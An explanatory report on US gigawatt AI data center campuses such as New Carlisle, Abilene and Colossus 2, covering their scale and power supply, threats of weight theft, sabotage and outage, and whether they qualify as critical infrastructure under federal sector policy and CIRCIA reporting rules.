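# Critical infrastructure status and government protection for gigawatt AI campuses

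## Gigawatt AI campuses and who protects them now

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of AI data centers on a single site that draws, or will draw when finished, about one gigawatt of electricity. One gigawatt is a billion watts, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The first American sites reached that size in 2026, and each cost tens of billions of dollars. Private companies own the sites and arrange their security. Because some of the most capable AI models are trained and run there, these campuses raise the question of whether the United States should help protect them and treat them as critical infrastructure, the legal term for systems whose loss would do the country debilitating harm.

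Debate over the status and protection of gigawatt AI campuses tends to conflate four things, any one of which a campus can have without the others. The government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, and a data center may belong to one of them. The Secretary of Energy can designate a site as a critical defense facility if its electricity supply matters to national defense. A company can build on leased federal land. The government can also protect a site, with measures ranging from threat warnings to armed guards and air defense.

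### Size, cost and power supply

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts three American campuses at the top for November 2026.

The largest campus stands on former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses Trainium2 chips there that Amazon designed and owns. The site covers 1,200 acres and has room for 30 planned buildings, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024, the first seven working buildings to June 2025 and the eighteenth to October 2026. The campus at Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Texas Standard reports that it has four million square feet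 of floor space on just over a thousand acres. OpenAI uses Nvidia chips there that belong to Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users.

| Campus | Power for computing | Capital cost | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Projected power for computing |
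|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | 818,000 | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | 1,112,000 | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| Abilene | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | 1,019,000 | 824 MW (complete) |

These figures are all estimates. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and is used to compare sites with different hardware. The power figures cover only the computing equipment. To estimate the whole facility's draw, Epoch AI multiplies them by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for most others, mainly to allow for cooling, which puts all three sites above a gigawatt. The true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about four times in five. For New Carlisle, that range is roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the three sites could easily be different. Abilene's number is the firmest,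 since Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts.

Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a campus at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion buys computing hardware. Its estimate for the first building at Abilene alone is $3.9 billion. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 large sites together hold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide. A campus with the equivalent of a million H100s therefore holds a little over 2 percent of the world's capacity. It holds a much larger share of the capacity of the company that depends on it, and Epoch AI expects Abilene to hold OpenAI's biggest cluster.

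The three sites get their electricity in different ways, which affects what needs guarding. New Carlisle runs on the existing grid. Amazon built it without new power plants or high-voltage lines, according to *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers*, a report from Cleanview, which tracks data center and energy projects. Abilene combined grid power with on-site gas turbines when Epoch AI described it in April 2026. Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026, when Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted about 59 gas turbines, with a capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts, on the grounds of an old power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was building its own 1.2-gigawatt plant. Protecting a campus of this kind includes protecting a power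 station as large as many that serve cities.

### Training a model and serving it

How much harm an outage does depends on whether the chips were training a model or serving one. Training means feeding a model enormous amounts of data and adjusting it until it performs well. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users. In *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper calling for faster government permits, Anthropic explains why the two need different buildings. Developers train the largest models mainly inside single data centers because the chips must work together over short physical links. A single request to a finished model needs far less power, and the answer comes back sooner if the data center is near the customer, so companies can spread inference over many smaller sites.

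Outages also affect training and serving users differently. If a campus loses power during a training run, the run stops, but users don't notice. Developers periodically save copies of the partly trained model, so when power returns they can resume from the last copy. They lose some hours of work plus the length of the outage. If the campus is beyond repair, the developer must find another of about the same size, and there are few. An outage at a site that serves users affects them within seconds, but the developer can redirect as many requests as its other sites have spare chips to handle.

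Anthropic expected in 2025 that a single training run would use a two-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. That forecast now looks high, since the largest site on Epoch AI's list for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts for computing. Still, Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

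A campus rarely does only training or only serving. Abilene's first two buildings were doing both in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, and companies can divide a site among several customers. Outsiders cannot see how a site's computing is divided. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for estimating how much computing each big developer devotes to research and how much to serving, but a company-wide estimate does not show what one campus is doing on a given day. To learn how much harm the loss of a particular site would cause, an official would have to ask the companies that use it.

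Rents give a rough idea of what the capacity is worth to a user. A SpaceX securities filing found by Cleanview shows that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or around $42 million a day, for computing at Colossus 2 and its older neighbor Colossus 1. The figure does not include losses to businesses that rely on the model.

### Theft, sabotage and loss of service

Security at a campus has to prevent three kinds of loss, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about another.

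Theft of model weights is the least visible threat. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. The campus keeps running, so the owner may not learn of the theft for a long time, and no repair can undo it. Guards help mainly against employees or intruders who try to reach the machines in person, because a thief with a stolen password or a way through a network flaw can copy the weights remotely.

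A saboteur may damage the chips, cooling plant or transformers, or tamper with software or a model in training. Tampering is harder to detect. The owner loses the damaged equipment and the months it takes to replace it. The model can survive the destruction of the whole campus if the developer keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere.

Loss of service means that the chips stop working for their users, whatever the reason. Tom's Hardware reported that a winter storm at Abilene disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days. Sabotage will usually interrupt service too, but the remedies differ. Fences and guards make an attack harder, while backup power and spare capacity at other sites shorten an outage from any cause.

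### Who protects a campus today

The company that runs the site is the first line of defense. It decides on fences, cameras, badges and background checks, and it can hire guards from a contractor. Allied Universal, one of the large guard companies, advertises security staff, visitor management, access control, video analytics, risk assessments and optional janitorial services for data centers on its sales page *Data Center Security & Facility Services*. Responsibility can be hard to place because several firms may share one campus, and the firm whose model weights are on the machines may not be the one that pays for the guards. In Abilene, Crusoe developed the buildings on a site belonging to Lancium, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

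Guards call the local police or sheriff if there is an armed intruder or a bomb threat. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (October 2026), former police official Paul Goldenberg notes that a company may run data centers in several states, while the department that responds has only a handful of officers on duty. The dispatcher sends whoever is free, and that officer may not learn how important the building is until reaching the gate. Goldenberg imagines a credible threat and an unexplained outage at the same facility on the same day. Police want to preserve evidence while the operator wants to restore service, and nobody has settled in advance who may authorize entry or who knows which services are down. The company's security plan doesn't resolve these questions because it covers the company's own staff and systems. Mike Chapman, the sheriff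 of Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers are especially dense, told Goldenberg that a meeting is a beginning but doesn't prove readiness. He recommends common protocols and live drills, such as testing whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at two in the morning.

Goldenberg writes from experience and doesn't count the unready departments, so the size of the problem is unknown. But there is a mismatch in scale between campuses and the communities around them. Meta is expanding a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, a community of 20,000 people, to five gigawatts (Meta, 2026). Colossus 2 has its computers in one state and its turbines in another, so two sets of local police are involved.

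Money need not be the obstacle to local protection. Greg Stallman, the police chief of Altoona, Iowa, argues in the Times Republican's *How can a data center help a police department?* (2026) that investment by Meta and other data center companies has added to his city's resources. His examples of company support are a library, a historical society and schools, and he does not mention any training or equipment for guarding the data centers. Loudoun County took in more than $875 million in data center taxes in a single year, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*, and in Richland Parish the new revenue paid for teachers' bonuses of over $50,000. Local governments decide whether any of this money goes to the sheriff. Goldenberg recommends that operators contribute directly, through joint exercises or specialized equipment, starting before construction.

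Federal agencies play a less direct role. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises owners who want its help, and the FBI investigates crimes and passes on warnings. Neither agency guards private campuses. Security professionals told Bloomberg Government that the FBI has been in touch with data center owners more often lately (*Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets*, 2026). The AI projects planned at the Department of Energy's Savannah River and Paducah sites differ from private campuses because the government is the landlord.

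### The argument for state protection

The case for a larger government role has five premises.

1. Losing a gigawatt AI campus would do national harm, beyond the loss to its owner and customers. The Department of Energy writes in this spirit when it describes data centers as a support for critical services and national security and calls American dominance in AI essential.

2. Present arrangements leave the campuses under-protected. Goldenberg's worry about local police belongs here, as does the testimony of experts who told a House subcommittee that the federal government must do more to recognize what an attack on a data center could do, which Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026.

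3. The owner cannot or will not close the gap. "Cannot" would mean that the company lacks the legal powers, the intelligence or the weapons that the threat demands. "Will not" would mean that it could pay for more security but has too little reason to, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

4. Government protection would close the gap. The particular help on offer, whether a warning, a security standard or a guard force, would have to work against the particular loss in question.

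5. The benefit would exceed the cost. The cost includes public money, the burden of any new rules on the companies, and whatever the same guards, analysts and equipment would otherwise have protected.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold for the same loss and the same kind of help. For example, someone might accept all five for federal intelligence on the theft of model weights but reject the third for guards at the gate, reasoning that a company able to spend $39 billion on a campus can afford to hire its own.

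## When a site counts as critical infrastructure

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, passed after the September 11 attacks. The term covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The definition is still law. Later statutes and presidential directives use it or vary it slightly, according to *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service review for members of Congress.

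No single official decides whether a building meets the definition. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes a similar judgment when choosing assets for a classified priority list, and judges use a related definition when they sentence people for certain computer crimes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, state and local authorities decided which workplaces were critical enough to stay open, and some states wrote CISA's advisory guidelines into their own rules. A gigawatt AI campus could therefore count as critical infrastructure for one purpose but not another.

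### What the words cover

A campus is a physical asset, and the model weights stored there are a virtual one. All the data centers that serve one company's models form a system, along with the networks between them. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes how the guidance for the priority list distinguishes these categories. A single facility at a fixed location is one asset even if it has many buildings, so the whole New Carlisle campus would be one asset. Several facilities form a cluster if a single event could disrupt them together with regional or national consequences. The Department of Homeland Security saw the need for clusters in 2008, when Hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries and cut the national supply of some petrochemicals. Colossus 2 and its gas turbines across the state line might be a cluster.

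Critical infrastructure status can depend on whether the unit assessed is a single campus or a provider's whole system. Losing every data center that serves a popular model would do far more harm than losing any one of them, so the whole system might meet the definition even if no single campus does.

Under the phrase "incapacity or destruction", a site's status depends on what would happen if it stopped working or were destroyed. The cause and the likelihood of an attack don't matter. An ice storm that stops the cooling counts as much as a bomb, and poor security doesn't make a campus more critical, although it may mean the campus needs more help.

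"Debilitating impact" is the hardest phrase to apply because the statute gives no numerical threshold for it. The price of the site is a poor guide. If a fire destroyed a $39 billion campus with little effect on the public, the owner would suffer an enormous loss, but the campus would not have been vital to the United States. The core of the legal test is therefore also the first premise of the argument for state protection, that the harm would reach well beyond the owner and its customers.

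### Protecting assets or keeping functions running

The idea behind the statute goes back at least to the years between the world wars, when American and British military theorists proposed to win wars by bombing the enemy's industry. During the Second World War, Allied planners searched for the few plants whose loss would cripple the Axis economy. The Congressional Research Service recounts that they had persistent trouble finding them. Raids that hit their targets often achieved less than the planners hoped because the rest of the economy adapted. Since the late 1990s, American officials have faced the same problem in deciding which facilities to protect.

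One response is to protect assets. Officials list the facilities whose loss would do the most damage, then harden them. The 2001 definition suits this approach, which dominated federal policy in the following decade.

The other response is to keep functions running. Officials start with a service that the country needs, such as electricity or medical care, and ask how it could continue if some of the facilities behind it failed. They look for hidden dependencies, write contingency plans and build in redundancy. If this works, each facility becomes less critical. A presidential directive moved federal policy in this direction in 2013, and in 2019 CISA published 55 "national critical functions". CISA breaks each function into systems and then into assets. For example, it breaks "supply water" into public water systems and then into treatment plants.

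Applied to AI, the same method would start with a function such as "provide medical care". An analyst would find the hospital tasks that stop without an AI model, identify the company that supplies the model, and only then ask which sites can run it. The remedy might be a second supplier or a procedure for doing the tasks by hand, whereas an analyst focused on protecting assets would start with physical security at the campus, such as fences.

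Neither approach is enough alone. Redundancy takes years to build when chips and power are scarce, and a site without substitutes may need guarding in the meantime. The list of functions is also little help in setting priorities. Two regional CISA advisers told GAO that the 55 functions were not ranked, which made everything equally critical. Federal policy now combines the two approaches, and NSM-22, a 2024 presidential memorandum, restored some emphasis on identifying the most important owners.

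### From 160 assets to 77,069, and back to 1,404

Federal officials have tried for more than twenty years to list critical assets. In the summer of 2003, the new Department of Homeland Security named 160, choosing sites where an attack could kill many people or badly damage the national economy. Under pressure from Congress, it expanded the list to 1,849 later that year. It then asked the states for nominations, and by January 2006 its National Asset Database held 77,069 entries.

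The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) reports that the database included petting zoos, a bourbon festival, a doughnut shop and 1,305 casinos. California entered the Bay Area's whole rail transit system as one asset, while New York entered 739 subway stations separately. Indiana had 8,591 assets, more than any other state and 50 percent more than New York. Numerical thresholds didn't prevent the excess. The department had asked for shopping malls of more than a million square feet, but only 399 of the 3,773 malls in the database were that large. The database marked just 14 percent of entries as nationally significant and gave no determination for another 43 percent.

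The department said critics had misread the database. It was an inventory officials could use to draw up lists of critical assets, and the department had a separate list of about 2,200 assets it did consider critical, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, *Critical Infrastructure: The National Asset Database*. This defense answers the ridicule, but it doesn't explain how officials would have used an inventory in which one state counted a railway and another counted platforms.

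Congress intervened in 2007. It required a national database and, separately, a single prioritized list of assets and systems whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top level. CISA ranks them by four kinds of consequence:

- fatalities
- economic loss
- the length of a mass evacuation
- damage to national security

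To reach the top level, an asset must pass the threshold for at least two of the four. The thresholds are not public, but the top level is for losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks. Few people work at a data center, and its destruction would rarely force a city to evacuate. A campus could therefore reach the top level only by passing both the economic and the national security thresholds, unless an outage killed people elsewhere, for example by disabling hospitals.

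Nine of the 12 CISA regional advisers whom GAO interviewed questioned the list's relevance and usefulness, as did all 10 of the outside infrastructure representatives. One adviser called the estimates of consequences "a total guess". Water sector officials said the list had not helped them prepare for a major hurricane in 2017, because it could include a hospital but omit the water system that the hospital needed to avoid evacuating. An AI campus could similarly be missing from the list if the people assessing a hospital didn't know which data center its software relied on.

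Nominations come mainly from the states, and many states had stopped sending them. GAO found that Tennessee, which now hosts the computers of Colossus 2, and Mississippi, which hosts its turbines, submitted nothing new between fiscal years 2017 and 2021. Indiana submitted new nominations once. CISA has since changed its procedures to get an answer from every state each year. According to GAO's follow-up, CISA also reviewed the thresholds and decided in March 2024 to keep them, but for fiscal year 2025 it told states they could nominate assets on the basis of a cyberattack.

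A place on the federal critical infrastructure list brings a campus little benefit and does not give its owner guards or money. The number of listed assets in a state made up about 10 percent of the formula for one federal grant program, but that money goes to states. CISA staff also use the list to decide which facilities to watch when a hurricane approaches.

### The criteria for a new sector

The government can also recognize a whole industry as a critical infrastructure sector, adding it to the existing 16. The Department of Homeland Security (2021) proposed a test for new sectors in a report that Congress had required and CISA prepared. The report lists five questions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a separate sector for AI, combines the first two in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, giving four criteria:

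1. The candidate is a logical collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption could have debilitating effects on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing policies and institutions do not fully deal with the risks.
4. The main participants need a partnership beyond those they already have.

CISA would work through the questions with other agencies and the industry, and recommend a new sector if every answer was yes. The report describes this as a deliberation that may produce several alternatives and warns against treating it as a fixed algorithm. In the White House's *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership* (2022), President Biden told Congress he had found no critical concerns with the report's findings or recommendations.

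Only the criterion about disruption closely follows the 2001 definition. The criteria about existing policies and partnerships test whether a new sector would be useful, so a vital industry could still fail them because another sector already covers it.

A site in a critical infrastructure sector is not necessarily vital. CISA's proposed rule on reporting cyberattacks, for example, would cover large companies in a sector even if they own nothing that meets the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. If AI became a critical infrastructure sector, whether a particular campus was critical would still depend on what it does and what happens when it stops.

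### A training campus that goes dark for a month

Suppose a campus that only trains new models loses power for a month. This is certainly incapacity, but hospitals, banks and ordinary users notice nothing. The developer can resume from its last saved copy, and it releases its next model about a month late. Judging by Anthropic's rent at the two Colossus sites, the wasted month may cost more than a billion dollars, a loss borne by one company and its investors.

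The outage would count as debilitating only if national security depended on the next model arriving on time. It might, if a defense agency were waiting for a particular capability or a foreign rival were so close behind that a month's delay would change who leads. But someone would have to show this for the specific model, and the government could still use every existing model in the meantime. Losing one training site for a month would do far less damage than Hurricane Katrina did. The case would be much stronger if an attack destroyed several of the largest sites at once.

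### A campus that serves hospitals and banks

A campus has a stronger claim to critical infrastructure status if it processes AI requests from essential services, because an outage could hurt people within hours. How much stronger depends on what those services use AI for and whether they can manage without it.

In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees used AI applications at least several times a week. More than 90 percent of federal workers now use AI or plan to, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). It also notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed federal agencies and infrastructure companies to build AI into their daily operations, so some of the growing dependence results from federal policy.

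Surveys of this kind measure use, not dependence. An official who uses a chatbot to draft letters could still write them without it. The defense and industry uses that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes are more serious: the military has used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran, banks use AI to detect fraud, and grid operators use it to predict which equipment will fail. But by 2024 banks had been detecting fraud with AI for over a decade, and researchers and companies had long used machine learning on grid data. The first American gigawatt campuses date from 2026, so much of this work began on other computers and may still run on them. Interest in AI can also far exceed reliance on it. In a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, 60 percent of companies had evaluated AI systems built for business use, but only 5 percent had put one into production. That second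 figure has probably risen since.

In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The strongest argument that dependence will grow is their expectation that AI will gradually displace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They also point out that a model failure at a bank may give a customer a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power or water.

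The failure of SpaceXAI's computing center in Memphis on September 3, 2026 offered a partial test. Some services of its Grok chatbot were down for about three and a half hours, and ChatGPT and Claude had outages the same morning. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic, which rents capacity in Memphis, blamed its own outage on an infrastructure problem, but nobody has confirmed a common cause. The tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT alone, according to the International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

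Three of the main American providers had service problems at the same time for a few hours. Xinhua reported frustrated users but no failure at a hospital, bank or utility. This suggests that in September essential services could do without these models for a morning, or had other ways to run them. It is little evidence of how they would manage in a month-long outage, when backlogs would build up and temporary staff would run out.

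On this evidence, a campus is critical only if it supports a task that cannot wait, that staff can no longer do by hand, and that no other site can take over. Having hospitals and banks as customers is not enough. Few such tasks are publicly documented today, but there will be more if Pendleton and colleagues are right about staffing.

### A campus whose work can move

CISA had to judge a loss of this kind in May 2021, after a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern states. GAO describes how the agency used its critical functions to assess the effects. The shutdown was dangerous because the alternatives could carry little extra fuel. The Plantation Pipeline, which runs parallel to part of the Colonial, was already operating at or near capacity. Trucks could carry some fuel, but qualified drivers were scarce.

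An invented example shows how the same reasoning works for AI. A provider can answer at most 100 million requests an hour, and its customers send 90 million in the busiest hours. One campus handles 30 million of these. The provider's other sites handle the remaining 60 million and could take 10 million more. The campus then fails and takes 30 days to restore.

The other sites take over 10 million of the campus's 30 million requests. The remaining 20 million go unanswered, which is 22 percent of demand. A 22 percent shortage for 30 days is equivalent to a complete outage of 6.7 days. As a formula:

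Lost service = (campus load − spare capacity elsewhere) ÷ total demand × days to recover

If spare capacity at least equals the campus load, the loss is zero. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps demand at 90 million.

| Assumptions | Campus load (millions per hour) | Spare capacity elsewhere (millions per hour) | Unmet demand | Days to recover | Equivalent days of complete outage |
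|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 10 | 22% | 30 | 6.7 |
| Repair takes half as long | 30 | 10 | 22% | 15 | 3.3 |
| Campus handles a third less | 20 | 10 | 11% | 30 | 3.3 |
| Spare capacity doubles | 30 | 20 | 11% | 30 | 3.3 |
| Spare capacity triples | 30 | 30 | 0% | 30 | 0 |

An outage causes a shortage only if the campus load exceeds the provider's spare capacity. Faster repair can shorten that shortage but not prevent it. The provider could prevent it by buying or renting enough chips to cover the difference, or by taking chips off training until the campus is repaired. Customers would then lose service only while their requests move, even if the repair took a year.

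Even the starting case need not harm essential services. Suppose hospitals, banks and utilities send 5 million of the 90 million requests. The surviving sites can answer 70 million, 14 times as many as these customers send. If the provider serves them first, they lose no service. If it cuts everyone's service equally, they lose 22 percent of theirs for a month. Whether the outage is a national problem therefore depends on how much working capacity essential users can reach, which a rule giving them priority would increase without adding chips.

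The example optimistically assumes that the other sites already have the right model installed, that the networks can carry the traffic, and that the spare capacity doesn't fail together with the campus. The last assumption failed on September 3, when Grok and Claude went down at the same time. The coding tool Cursor also had problems, the International Business Times reported, although its use of models from several providers should have protected it. CISA officials told GAO about a similar weakness in the national priority list. The failure of one large transformer may be too small to qualify for the list, but an attacker who exploits the same flaw in many transformers could black out a region. A fault in software that several campuses share would be a comparable danger, and protecting any one campus would not remove it.

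A provider that pays for spare capacity makes each of its campuses less critical than if it ran every site at its limit. If critical status brought valuable protection at public expense, the government would therefore be rewarding providers that had saved money on backup. It could avoid this by offering protection only to providers that have a plan for moving essential work.

### A campus that keeps running while a thief copies the weights

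If a thief copies the model weights but customers still get answers as usual, the campus has been neither incapacitated nor destroyed. The theft therefore falls outside the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, however much it damages national security.

If copying model weights counts as destroying a virtual asset, because much of their value lies in rivals not having them, then any sufficiently valuable trade secret would be critical infrastructure. A hostile government could also use the stolen model to attack the power grid, but then the asset in danger of incapacity is the grid, which is already critical infrastructure.

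Other official wordings come closer to covering theft but don't solve the problem. CISA's definition of a critical function refers to "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". Corruption would cover secretly altering a model but not copying it, since the original would still work as well as before. A 2003 presidential directive told agencies to guard against efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" critical infrastructure. "Exploit" could reasonably include theft, but a new directive replaced that one in 2013.

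The gap matters less for a campus that belongs to a sector on other grounds. According to the Department of Homeland Security, each sector has a lead federal agency, which by law passes on warnings about cyber threats and recommends measures against the "destruction, compromise, and disruption" of systems and assets. Stolen weights are a clear case of compromise. The risk of theft can therefore justify federal help for a campus already in a sector, even though it is a weak basis for calling the campus critical.

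The training campus may hold the most advanced model weights in the country before anyone else has a copy, which makes it the most attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. But it has the weakest claim to be critical infrastructure, because so few people would notice if it stopped running.

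## Where AI data centers fit in the 16 US sectors

AI data centers already belong to a critical infrastructure sector, information technology, whether or not anyone has shown that losing one would harm the nation. Each sector has a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency, that helps owners identify threats, assess risks and respond to incidents. The president decides the list of sectors, but the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021 also sets out the lead agencies' duties.

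The current list of sectors comes from NSM-22, a memorandum the Biden White House issued on April 30, 2024. It kept the same 16 as a 2013 directive. The lead agencies below are as listed in a summary by the law firm Freshfields and in CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
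| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

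CISA does most of Homeland Security's share of this work, including for the information technology and communications sectors. It is also the national coordinator for all 16 sectors.

Since the 1990s, presidents had relied mainly on voluntary partnerships with industry. NSM-22 was more assertive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). It directed agencies with regulatory powers to use them to set minimum security requirements, and directed lead agencies to propose new powers where they needed them. It also required a new risk plan every two years for each sector and for the country as a whole. But Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), told a House subcommittee in April that the latest finished national plan dated from 2013.

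### Whether NSM-22 is still in force

NSM-22 appears to be in force in December 2026, but its future is uncertain. A new president can withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress. The Trump administration has also announced a review of all critical infrastructure policies, including this one, as Montgomery noted in his April testimony.

Two later documents suggest that NSM-22 has survived so far. In June, President Trump signed a new policy on the government's national security systems and rescinded two older directives. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* identifies them as National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8, not NSM-22. In November, the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) still cited NSM-22 to tell companies which 16 sectors a coming federal rule would cover, though a lawyers' guide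 is weaker evidence than an official statement. Policy is also still changing. Later that month, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort across the government.

If the president withdrew NSM-22, the lead agencies would keep the duties that Congress gave them. But a new presidential document would have to list the sectors, or the agencies would have duties toward industries that nobody had officially identified.

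### Information technology, communications and the customers' sectors

The information technology sector has unusually loose boundaries. CISA's *Introduction to the Information Technology Sector Risk Management Agency* describes it as a sector of functions, made up of physical assets and virtual systems and networks. These functions include all the processes involved in creating IT products and services. This description is broad enough to cover both a campus that trains models and has no outside customers and one that answers millions of requests an hour.

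The second candidate is the communications sector, which consists of wireless, broadcast, satellite, wireline and cable operators, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. The fiber lines that connect a campus to the outside world fit this description better than the buildings that house the chips. But Montgomery places data centers and cloud computing partly in both sectors. He notes that the government last updated its sector definitions more than a decade ago, and that the two industries have grown together since. He wants Congress to make CISA explain where it thinks data centers belong. The published plan for the communications sector, which might have settled the matter, dates from 2015. CISA gave GAO a newer one in September 2025, but Montgomery could not find it online.

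Other sectors are connected to a campus through its customers and suppliers. If a hospital uses an AI model, the hospital is in the healthcare sector and the data center stays in information technology. But the Department of Health and Human Services then has a reason to care about the data center, and it may understand better than CISA how an outage would affect patients. The same is true of the Treasury and banks, or the Department of Defense and its contractors. A campus with its own power station, like Colossus 2, also has the kind of equipment the Department of Energy deals with.

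### Who is in charge

Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the April hearing, argued that the current framework does not make clear which agency should understand the risk to data centers, coordinate with the industry or lead the response to an attack. Scott Algeier directs the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC), through which technology companies share warnings about threats. He replied that data centers were "integrated already" into discussions of critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports both remarks.

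Ogles's complaint is weaker than it sounds if it concerns only the overlap between information technology and communications, because CISA leads the federal work with both. The complaint is stronger for incidents that also affect sectors led by other agencies. Suppose saboteurs damage the turbines at Colossus 2 and a bank loses the AI model that screens its payments. The Department of Energy leads on power, CISA on computing and the Treasury on banking, while the FBI looks for the saboteurs. As national coordinator, CISA should bring the others together, but the sector list alone doesn't specify whom the operator should call first or which agency decides if they disagree.

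Algeier can point to the special interest group for data centers that IT-ISAC announced in April 2024. Its members share intelligence and can use more than 175 "playbooks" on the methods of particular attackers. According to its membership sheet, the group is open to firms that build, design or operate data centers, rent space in them or depend on their own. Both the owner of a campus and the AI developer that uses it could therefore join, and would get regular meetings, mailing lists and a secure chat platform. The group gives the industry a place to exchange warnings, but Ogles's question about the federal response remains open because a private membership body cannot direct federal agencies.

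### Warnings and free assessments

Day to day, being in a sector gives a company access to help that it may accept or ignore. CISA offers free cybersecurity and physical security services, and the sharing centers pass on threat information. The Congressional Research Service found that some government initiatives in these partnerships drew little interest, while others seem to have helped active communities of specialists form.

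Prompt warning of a specific, credible threat is probably the most valuable thing the sector system can give a gigawatt campus, because no company can buy secret intelligence about who is planning an attack. NSM-22 ordered the director of national intelligence to report on how well agencies share intelligence with infrastructure owners, and to issue guidance on giving such warnings. Free assessments are more useful to a small water utility than to the owner of a gigawatt campus, which can hire its own assessors.

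### Reporting a cyberattack

The clearest legal duty that will come with sector membership is to report cyberattacks. Congress created it in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency published a draft in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

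On October 1, 2026, after missing another target in September, CISA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the office still had the rule on November 11. The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, reporting to CISA under this system is voluntary for private companies.

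The draft covers any company that operates in one of the 16 sectors and is too large to count as a small business. It also covers some smaller firms, including communications providers of any size. The roughly 316,000 covered organizations would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, and keep the related records for two years. CISA could subpoena companies that failed to report, and the government could take them to court.

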